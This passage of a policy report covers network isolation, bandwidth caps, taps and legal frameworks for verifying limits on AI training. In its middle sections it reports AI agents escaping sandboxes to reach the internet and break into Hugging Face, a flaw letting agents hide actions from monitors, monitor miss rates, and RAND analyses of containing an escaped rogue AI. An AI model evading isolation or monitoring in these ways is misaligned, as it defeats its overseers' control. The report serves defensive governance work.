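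An existing proposal would require registration only above 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Fifty older A100 accelerators stay just under that limit but have 4,000 GB of fast memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s, so they can hold a much larger model. Rahman would close this gap by also requiring registration above 1,280 GB of memory. He estimates that this would reduce the largest model that fits on an unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would then need about five times as many nodes to produce an equally good model, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost roughly 50% more.

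A 50% increase would not stop a determined company. The extra nodes may matter more, because each one adds purchases, premises and staff that investigators could find. Searching one node could also produce evidence about the rest. Rahman advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time, since newer methods allow training to continue after some sites are lost.

His verdict on bandwidth caps applies to connections that anyone can buy, at sites a government has not found. A government can therefore consistently oppose caps on the internet and support them inside declared data centres, where the verifier can inspect the cables and the limit slows only the operator that accepted it. But the stricter the caps, the more a violator gains by moving the work to undeclared sites, where chip records and informants are more likely to expose it than network monitoring is.

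## Cutting machines and networks off

Isolated machines can keep computing even though they can no longer exchange data. If an operator cuts the links between pods, a training run spread over them can't combine its updates, but each pod can continue training alone. On Lucid Computing's assumptions, a single rack training alone could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months. Isolation is therefore most useful as a quick first step that gives staff or inspectors time to save evidence and shut the machines down.

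### Inside a data centre

The weakest tools separate machines by labelling their packets. On Ethernet, a switch can assign each port to a virtual network (VLAN) and mark packets with that network's number. Machines on different VLANs then cannot reach each other directly, although they share the same switches and cables. InfiniBand uses 16-bit partition keys. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and one marks the machine as a full or limited member. Two machines can communicate only if the 15 bits match and at least one is a full member. A central program called the subnet manager assigns the keys, and network adapters check the key in each packet.

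An administrator can change these labels in seconds without disturbing jobs that stay inside one partition. Whoever controls the switches or the subnet manager can reverse the change just as quickly, and under an international agreement the operator normally has that control. Labels on Ethernet or InfiniBand don't affect NVLink, so the 72 accelerators in a rack stay connected unless the administrator divides NVLink separately.

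Packet rules are more precise. A switch can hold a list of permitted sources, destinations and types of traffic, and drop everything else at full speed. A DPU can apply similar rules beside each server, and keep applying them after an intruder or AI agent takes over the server. In NVIDIA's GB300 machines, the DPU could cut a server off from stored models, staff logins and users' requests, but could not stop it from exchanging gradients, because the DPU is not on the network between accelerators.

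A one-way link, or data diode, has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no change of settings can send data back. Ordinary network connections rely on replies, so the equipment on each side has to imitate them, and the sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. A diode pointing into a pod would let an operator load models but would prevent gradient synchronisation and answers to users. Adding a second diode for the answers would restore a two-way path, so the outgoing link would still need a bandwidth cap.

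Physical disconnection leaves no setting to falsify, and inspectors can confirm it by looking. The time it takes depends on which links are disconnected. In nacicankaya's example of a site with 200,000 accelerators, each accelerator has one link that leaves its group of 256. If a technician needed ten seconds per cable, 50 technicians would take about 11 hours to separate all the groups. Unplugging the few fibres at the site's edge would take minutes, but all 200,000 accelerators could still work together. Optical switches could separate the groups in under a second if the operator had installed them beforehand.

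The times in the table are rough figures for ordinary equipment, not measurements from AI clusters.

| Method | What enforces it | Time to act | What it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual networks and partition keys | Settings in switches, adapters and the subnet manager | Seconds | Traffic between partitions |
| Packet rules | Switch chips or DPUs | Seconds to minutes | All traffic that the rules do not permit |
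| One-way link | The lack of a transmitter at one end | Permanent once installed | All traffic in one direction, including replies |
| Unplugged cables | A gap in the line | Minutes at the edge, hours for all internal links | All traffic on those links |
| Power cut | Circuit breakers | Seconds | All computing, and any work since the last checkpoint |

### Two failures at OpenAI

Isolation that depends on software and settings can fail even when the operator wants it to work. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test got past the controls separating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path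 you didn't know existed*, written by a manager at the security firm Forescout, compares such failures to a firewall rule that blocks one route while an overlooked connection leaves another open.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident and resumed on 1 October. It announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this training to offline environments. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents that need to practise browsing now use stored web pages, which the company calls an "offline world", and may communicate only with authorisation. OpenAI says it will keep these restrictions until its safeguards justify wider access.

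The company then had its own agents try to break out of the new environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them leave their isolated machines and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* carries OpenAI's own account of the test, in which the company says it repaired these weaknesses and found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had earlier found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

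Anthropic considers complex web research hard to simulate faithfully for offline training, and it considers isolating the training infrastructure delicate and expensive, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées* (2026). Developers who train agents to use the web therefore have a commercial reason to reconnect those agents.

In November OpenAI introduced a way to stop individual research jobs, which it describes in *Control Room*. Each job receives an identification number. Whenever the job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks with a central service that the job still has permission. After an order to stop a job, the software starts refusing its requests within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to temporarily stored permissions and reports that OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero. If the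 central service fails, the software refuses every request.

This method has the advantage of not relying on the research code to stop itself, but it cuts off model output rather than the network. The rest of a job may keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. A file transfer that the job had already started could therefore continue, and at 400 Gb/s it takes only 27 seconds to move a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The method also would not stop the initial training of a model on existing text, which requires no generated output. OpenAI has published no independent test results and no count of false alarms. Better evidence may follow, since METR has agreed to assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

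These barriers failed an operator that wanted them to hold, so a verifier has even more reason to prefer wiring it can inspect.

### On public networks

Outside a declared facility, a government has to act through internet providers. Its narrowest option is to make them drop traffic to and from listed IP addresses. Providers can do this in minutes, but the block may also cut off other customers who share an address, and a developer can often get a new one quickly.

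Withdrawing a route disconnects a whole site or company. The networks that make up the internet use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach. When a network withdraws an announcement, the others stop sending traffic to that block, usually within minutes. In October 2021 Facebook accidentally withdrew its own routes, and its services were offline for about six hours. Repairs were slow partly because the engineers' tools depended on the network they had to repair. Anyone planning a deliberate shutdown would face the same risk.

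Police and security companies have the most experience cutting off computations spread over many sites, because they have fought botnets for two decades. Infected computers look for instructions at certain domain names. With a court order, investigators can redirect those names to their own server, a technique called sinkholing. The infected computers then connect to the investigators' server, so investigators can count them and sometimes send a program that removes the infection. If the computers pass instructions directly to each other, investigators have to insert their own machines into the network.

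| Takedown | What the investigators or providers did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | Providers disconnected a company that hosted botnet controllers | Worldwide spam fell by more than half, then recovered in about four months |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Police redirected a peer-to-peer botnet | The original network did not recover, but a new version without the peer-to-peer design appeared within weeks |
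| Emotet, 2021 | Police in eight countries took over its servers | It returned after about ten months |
| Qakbot, 2023 | The FBI redirected some 700,000 infected computers and removed the infection | New versions appeared within four months |

All four came back in some form within a year. These are famous cases, not a random sample, so they do not give a general recovery rate. They suggest that cutting connections stops a network for months, not permanently, when the people in charge remain free. A secret training run should be harder to rebuild than a botnet if inspectors seize its hardware, because accelerators are expensive, while a botnet's owner pays almost nothing for a stranger's computer. If a government cuts only the connections, however, the developer keeps the accelerators and can plug them in somewhere else.

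### National filtering and general shutdowns

Russia has shown that a government can control traffic across thousands of separately owned networks. A 2019 law requires internet providers to install filtering boxes, known as TSPU, which the state regulator Roskomnadzor controls centrally. The boxes cost a few thousand dollars each, according to the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019). *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022) found that the system went from an idea to deployment in three years and that 70% of the boxes were within two network hops of the user.

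Filters this close to users can control traffic between two homes in the same country, which equipment at the border would miss. OONI, a project that measures internet censorship, found in *Censorship Chronicles* that most Russian networks blocked the same websites at the same time, which suggests central management. Blocking was already broad when internet providers did more of it themselves. Lantern, which makes anti-censorship software, has summarised measurements in which more than 90% of 98,098 listed domain names were blocked on nine of 14 home connections, and at least 49% on each of the other five.

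The boxes can slow traffic as well as block it. In 2021 Russia used them to limit connections to Twitter to about 150 kb/s. At that speed, one of Covenant-72B's 2 GB updates would take about 30 hours to send, compared with 20 minutes of training between updates. A state with such a system could therefore severely limit the bandwidth of chosen connections without slowing everyone else's.

A government would first need to know which connections to target. A 2026 report by the campaign group ACF concludes that Russian censors typically identify a workaround once it becomes "uniform, visible, and widely reused". Filters are therefore unlikely to find a one-off training run, but they could act on nodes that investigators have already identified. Filtering equipment also gives a government lasting power over what its citizens read, so only a very dangerous training run would justify building it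 for this purpose.

A government that cannot identify the nodes could shut down the whole country's internet. In January 2011, Egypt's providers withdrew most of the country's routes in less than an hour, and service returned after five days. The OECD put the direct cost at about $90 million, or $18 million a day. Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people. For the United States, that comes to about $800 million a day, and the figure is probably higher now that more of the economy runs online. A one-day shutdown would cost about 26 times as much as the $31 million of hardware in Rahman's 10²⁵ FLOP run at 100 Mb/s, and most of the loss would fall on people not involved in the run.

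### RAND's assessment of a global shutdown

The damage might be acceptable if the alternative were a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines what the United States could do about an AI that had escaped human control and spread around the world. It covers only measures that might work globally and that the country could take alone at short notice. It therefore excludes network segmentation and cutting power to data centres, though Vermeer calls these likely critical parts of an overall strategy.

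He considers three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Nearly all the large backbone networks would have to withdraw their routes at the same moment. Most of them are probably based outside the United States, and other networks' monitoring systems would probably detect the change and might undo it automatically.
- **Disabling the domain name system.** This system translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and software that already has the numerical addresses does not need the names.
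- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** More than 1,000 exchange points and 600 submarine cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

Vermeer finds the domain name system the easier target, but doubts that losing it would much hinder a capable AI. All three measures would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it occupied, and coordinate that work without the internet.

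Much of this argument depends on the assumption that the AI could find or build its own routes. A training run spread over many sites would be more vulnerable to partial disruption, because it would have to exchange large updates for months. A few slow surviving routes might be enough to pass on instructions but not to train a model. Even so, a run with all its sites in one country would not need submarine cables, so a global shutdown would be a very blunt way to stop it.

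The other two options also look unreliable. Exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth would produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics, but Vermeer calculates that covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them, and other nuclear powers might retaliate. Releasing specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue system or delete it would be more targeted. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, but it is speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

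*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adds the local measures that Vermeer's paper leaves out. Gruetzemacher, who peer reviewed Vermeer's paper, proposes steps that escalate with the danger when an AI deliberately resists control. Responders would first isolate particular systems, then segment or shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and finally cut the electricity supply. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to follow, he prefers automatic circuit breakers modelled on the trading halts of stock exchanges. He argues that operators could install these now with little political difficulty. He also wants backup arrangements for food, medicine and power, because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect it to be survivable.

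Nobody has tested this framework in a real emergency, but its distinction between deliberate and accidental loss of control is useful for network design. A simple automatic cut-off can be enough for systems that are malfunctioning, but a system that is trying to escape will look for paths the cut-off misses, as OpenAI's red-teaming agents did.

Another RAND paper is more optimistic about protecting infrastructure in advance. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to that paper, argues that defences able to stop a superintelligent AI when it tried to do harm would work whether the AI was rogue or controlled by a hostile state or company. This is a reason to invest in such defences, but not evidence that they would succeed.

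### Finding the nodes and stopping them together

Operators have to identify what to isolate before they can cut it off. According to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, Hugging Face discovered the July break-in itself, before OpenAI reported anything. OpenAI says its monitoring system did catch the September failure, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also claims that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the July break-in, but it made that claim after it knew what to look for.

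Anthropic has published weaker results for its own monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a test with 40 simulated attacks, in which the monitor had ten chances to detect each attack. It caught only eight of them every time and missed 20 every time, so a faster kill switch would not have helped against those 20.

People also need time to decide. OpenAI requires staff to pause a suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If they use the whole half hour, the 35 seconds that Control Room takes add only 2% to the delay. A decision between governments would take longer. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because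 this would shape the international response.

Gruetzemacher expects detection to be easier in the most catastrophic cases and argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. That expectation is plausible for an AI already causing visible damage. It does not apply to a secret training run, which may harm nobody until the model is finished and whose traffic an internet provider would probably not recognise.

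Finding one node is not enough either, since newer training methods tolerate the loss of sites. Rahman's cheapest run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 100 Mb/s uses 34 nodes. If inspectors closed one immediately and another each week, and the developer replaced none of them, the remaining nodes would still do about 16 weeks' worth of the full network's computing before the last one closed. In DiLoCo, every site also holds a complete copy of the model, so one surviving node would preserve the run's progress. After the first closure, the developer would know to hide a copy elsewhere.

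*Distributed and Decentralised Training* calls the extreme case the "no off-switch" problem. In a fully peer-to-peer run, new nodes could join without anyone's approval and get what they need from existing nodes, so shutting down the known nodes would not end the run as long as volunteers kept replacing them. No training system was fully peer-to-peer by mid-2025, although some developers had made it their goal.

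Inspectors need to identify as many nodes as they can before making the simultaneous visits that Rahman advises. They should also seize the hardware and look for stored copies before restoring any connections. Gruetzemacher gives the same advice for a rogue AI, which might leave dormant copies on other devices and restart once the restrictions end. If the nodes are in several countries, each government needs its own legal authority and has to keep the plan secret until the agreed hour. Waiting to find more nodes makes the operation more complete, but it also lets the run continue and makes a leak more likely.

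## Law, supply and the risk of misuse

A verifier needs a legal right to attach equipment to someone else's cables. No country appears to have passed a law granting this right for AI clusters. The United States came closest, with two texts that used network speed to define which clusters owners had to report.

### Clusters defined by network speed

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require owners of very large clusters to report their location and computing power. Machines counted as one cluster if they were in a single data centre, had connections of over 100 Gbit/s and had a combined theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The connections could be indirect, so if machine A was linked to B and B to C, all three belonged to the cluster.

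In September 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that would raise the network speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s (Mayer Brown, 2024) and drop the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre (Federal Register, 2024). Two campuses joined by fast fibre might therefore have counted as one cluster, although the rule still referred to "data center networking". The rule also did not specify whether 300 Gbit/s meant the speed of one link or the combined speed of all links.

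Every quarter, owners would have had to report any such cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, then answer BIS's questions within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. The rule relied on the companies' answers and did not provide for anyone to measure a network. However, its legal basis, the Defense Production Act of 1950, allows the president to order inspections of "premises or property" as well as records. No court has decided whether that power would cover permanent network taps.

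Neither text is in force. President Trump rescinded the executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The definition would have had a large gap anyway. In simulations by Douillard and colleagues, sites using low-communication training needed 1 to 5 Gb/s, at most one-sixtieth of the proposed limit. A company could have connected several clusters at 200 Gb/s and reported none of them, provided each stayed below 10²⁰ operations per second. It would still have had to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations.

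### A draft agreement with a much lower limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, which is the amount 16 H100s have and the memory limit Rahman recommends. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on a task together.

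| | 2023 executive order | 2024 proposed rule | 2025 draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, or either of the other two tests |
| Size of cluster | 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 10²⁰ operations per second | Over 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or over 1,280 GB of memory |
| Training runs | Report above 10²⁶ operations | Report above 10²⁶ operations | Approval needed above 10²² FLOP, banned above 10²⁴ |
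| Status | Rescinded | Apparently never finalised | Proposal by researchers |

Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gb/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people should not exceed it by accident. But a violator could also stay below it. The 34 nodes in Rahman's 100 Mb/s run have a combined bandwidth of only 3.4 Gb/s. The run would still break the agreement because the nodes work together on one task, but inspectors could establish this only after finding the nodes and working out what they were doing.

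The limit on cluster size is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training runs between those two figures would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, would fall in this range. The draft also bans further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

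Governments would have 120 days to move all covered clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list every chip's location, serial number where available, and connections to other chips. Verifiers could compare the listed connections with the cables they find, which would help them place taps and bandwidth caps. The scheme could begin before those devices were installed, because inspectors would have continuous physical access from the start.

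### The wiretapping precedent

The main precedent for building monitoring into networks by law is the US Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994. The FBI feared that digital telephone exchanges would make wiretaps impossible. Congress therefore required telephone companies to design networks that could deliver a suspect's calls to legally authorised investigators. Someone at the company has to activate each interception, and the police may not dictate the design of the equipment.

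Congress authorised $500 million for changes to equipment installed before 1995. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. The FBI spent much of the public money on software licences from a few switch manufacturers, so it did not have to negotiate with each telephone company.

The original deadline was October 1998. The industry did not publish a technical standard until December 1997, and then argued with the FBI over what else it should include, so regulators moved the main deadline to June 2000. In 2005 they extended the law to broadband and internet telephony, with a deadline of May 2007, more than twelve years after the law passed. The companies involved were domestic, and were dealing with their own government over a well-understood technology. Building a network tap that satisfies two rival states is harder, although a crisis could make governments move faster.

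CALEA also shows how built-in monitoring can become a target. In 2024 investigators discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into several large US telecoms companies, and the White House later put the number at nine or more. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Such information can show a foreign intelligence service which of its agents are under suspicion.

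Public accounts suggest that the hackers got in through ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched routers and stolen passwords, and reached the interception systems from inside. So CALEA may not have made the break-ins easier, but it gave the hackers more to steal. A Greek case is stronger evidence against built-in interception. In 2004 and 2005, intruders at Vodafone Greece secretly activated the interception software in the company's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

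In January 2025 the US telecoms regulator ruled that CALEA obliges companies to secure their networks against intrusions. It withdrew the ruling ten months later.

### Privacy and power

A tap at the edge of an AI data centre uses an optical splitter to copy what people ask a chatbot, which may include their illnesses, legal troubles or unpublished work. The splitter sends all of this to a recorder, and only the recorder's design determines what it keeps. A government that controlled the recorder could later reprogram it to store whole conversations or search for particular people, a danger illustrated by Russia's filtering boxes. A compromised tap could also leak a company's model weights.

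Bandwidth caps reveal little, but whoever controls them could slow a competitor or a critic. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification device that can also enforce the rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve each enforcement action. They want to limit verification to work that uses thousands of chips for months, so that smaller users are left alone. The draft agreement conflicts with that safeguard, because its limit of 16 H100s would bring many universities and small companies under inspection. Lower limits catch more distributed training but put more people under surveillance.

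Defenders of taps reply that a tap can store hashes instead of contents. This is a good answer to the Salt Typhoon problem, because an intruder who copied a log of hashes could not read the original conversations from it. It also makes these taps quite different from CALEA interception, which exists to deliver contents.

Hashing does not remove all the risk. The operator has to keep a readable archive of the original traffic, which it might otherwise have deleted. Hackers could steal that archive, and courts could demand parts of it for unrelated cases. Random samples of internal traffic may have to stay unhashed. The log also records when data moved and how much, which can be sensitive even without the contents. In 2014 the European Union's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls and messages for up to two years, although it did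 not cover their contents.

A log for AI verification does not need to include names or phone numbers, so it could be much less intrusive than those records were. In the safest arrangement, the operator can inspect the recorder and see everything that leaves it, as with the Secure Gateway Device, and the law forbids the verifier from collecting the contents of traffic. These protections do not help when internet providers do the monitoring, because the addresses at each end of a connection are the evidence.

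Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) lists surveillance systems for telecommunications networks among the products for which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned new export controls. If BIS defines these systems to include network taps, a verifier might need an export licence to install an American tap abroad.

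Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse their proposed agreement, which would centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This argument depends on their view that superintelligence may come soon. It also does little to prevent abuse of the monitoring itself. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency to guard against that abuse.

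### Equipment, installation and cost

Few companies make the equipment that carries AI traffic. Broadcom and NVIDIA supply most of the switch chips in AI clusters, and NVIDIA dominates InfiniBand. Optical modules come from a wider group that includes InnoLight and Eoptolink in China and Coherent and Lumentum in the United States. As with CALEA, a government could cover most of the market by regulating a few manufacturers. But China would not trust a monitoring function in an American switch, nor would the United States trust one in a Chinese optical module.

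Splitters and FPGAs are easier to obtain from several suppliers. Applying nacicankaya's design to all 20.2 million frontier AI chips would require about 15,000 FPGAs for edge taps and 79,000 for random sampling inside data centres. These figures are rough minimums, since every small site would need at least one device. Delivery times are hard to predict, and some FPGAs took more than a year to arrive during the 2021–2022 chip shortage.

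Installing the parts inside data centres could take longer than buying them. In that design, random sampling needs one splitter per accelerator. If each took five minutes to fit, 50 technicians would need about eight weeks for a site with 200,000 accelerators. That is within the 120 days the draft agreement allows for registering clusters, but every country would be competing for the same technicians. Edge taps involve far fewer fibres, so they could be installed first.

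Replacing the chips would be slower. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop on-chip monitoring that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. Factories would then have to produce enough of the new chips. Scher and colleagues think engineers could instead retrofit existing chips in one to two years if governments had already located those chips.

The parts for taps would add less than 1% to the cost of most facilities, so income lost during installation may be the larger expense. CALEA's division of costs would be a sensible model for the taps, with governments paying to retrofit existing data centres and operators paying for taps in new ones, where they are cheaper because they can be planned from the start. The draft agreement would fund its inspectorate with contributions from the leading states. In the United States, owners might be entitled to compensation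 if the government took their chips.

### How soon it could work

Published feasibility estimates differ mainly because they address different questions. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave some of the shortest timelines. They estimated that bandwidth caps would take less than two years because they thought caps needed only minor changes to existing technology. They gave a similar estimate for one version of a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and control which other chips that chip could contact. But they warned that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of research, and that inspectors would need more physical access in the meantime.

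Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around both on-chip features and external devices such as taps until researchers make substantial progress on technical problems. They think only measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, could start with little preparation.

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing in July 2026, sound more confident. They expect existing proposals to be enough to keep known facilities from breaking an agreement. Much of that confidence comes from inspectors' ability, as a last resort, to cut the power to chips they cannot verify. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and they caution that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may arise first. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

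A bandwidth cap with a switch that inspectors can see is therefore plausible within two years of serious work starting. Evidence from taps that both rivals accept will probably take longer. Nearly two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimate, the best documented cap experiment is still Sarbakysh and Moskvin's software monitor on four accelerators. This reflects scarce government funding more than any proven technical obstacle.

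### Hardware outside the agreement

A national law can reach some computers abroad. The BIS rule would have covered foreign branches of American companies. The 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) also called for foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify their foreign customers and record the internet addresses they used. But a physical tap is harder to require across borders than reporting, because it needs the permission of the country where the data centre is located.

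Countries that stay out of an agreement would have no duty to admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues would deny these countries AI chips and chipmaking machines, and then turn to sanctions. Koopmanschap and Barten consider denying supplies feasible for new chips because TSMC makes nearly all of the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Denying supplies would not recover chips that are already abroad. Of the 20.2 million chips Epoch AI counted, 4.5 million have no identified corporate owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search. Controls on networking equipment would be weaker because China makes its own switches and optical modules.

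Taiwan is a special case because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as part of its territory. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, but it accepts inspections under a separate arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Recent American policy has not moved towards such controls. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). A presidential order in June set up voluntary government oversight of advanced models. Crowell &amp; Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* calls it broader than Biden's order, though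 Biden's made reporting compulsory.

No government appears to have announced a pilot, bill or procurement in 2026 for taps, bandwidth caps or enforced segmentation in AI data centres. The closest things to a trial are Amodo Design's pilot on one rack and Lucid Computing's planned testbed.
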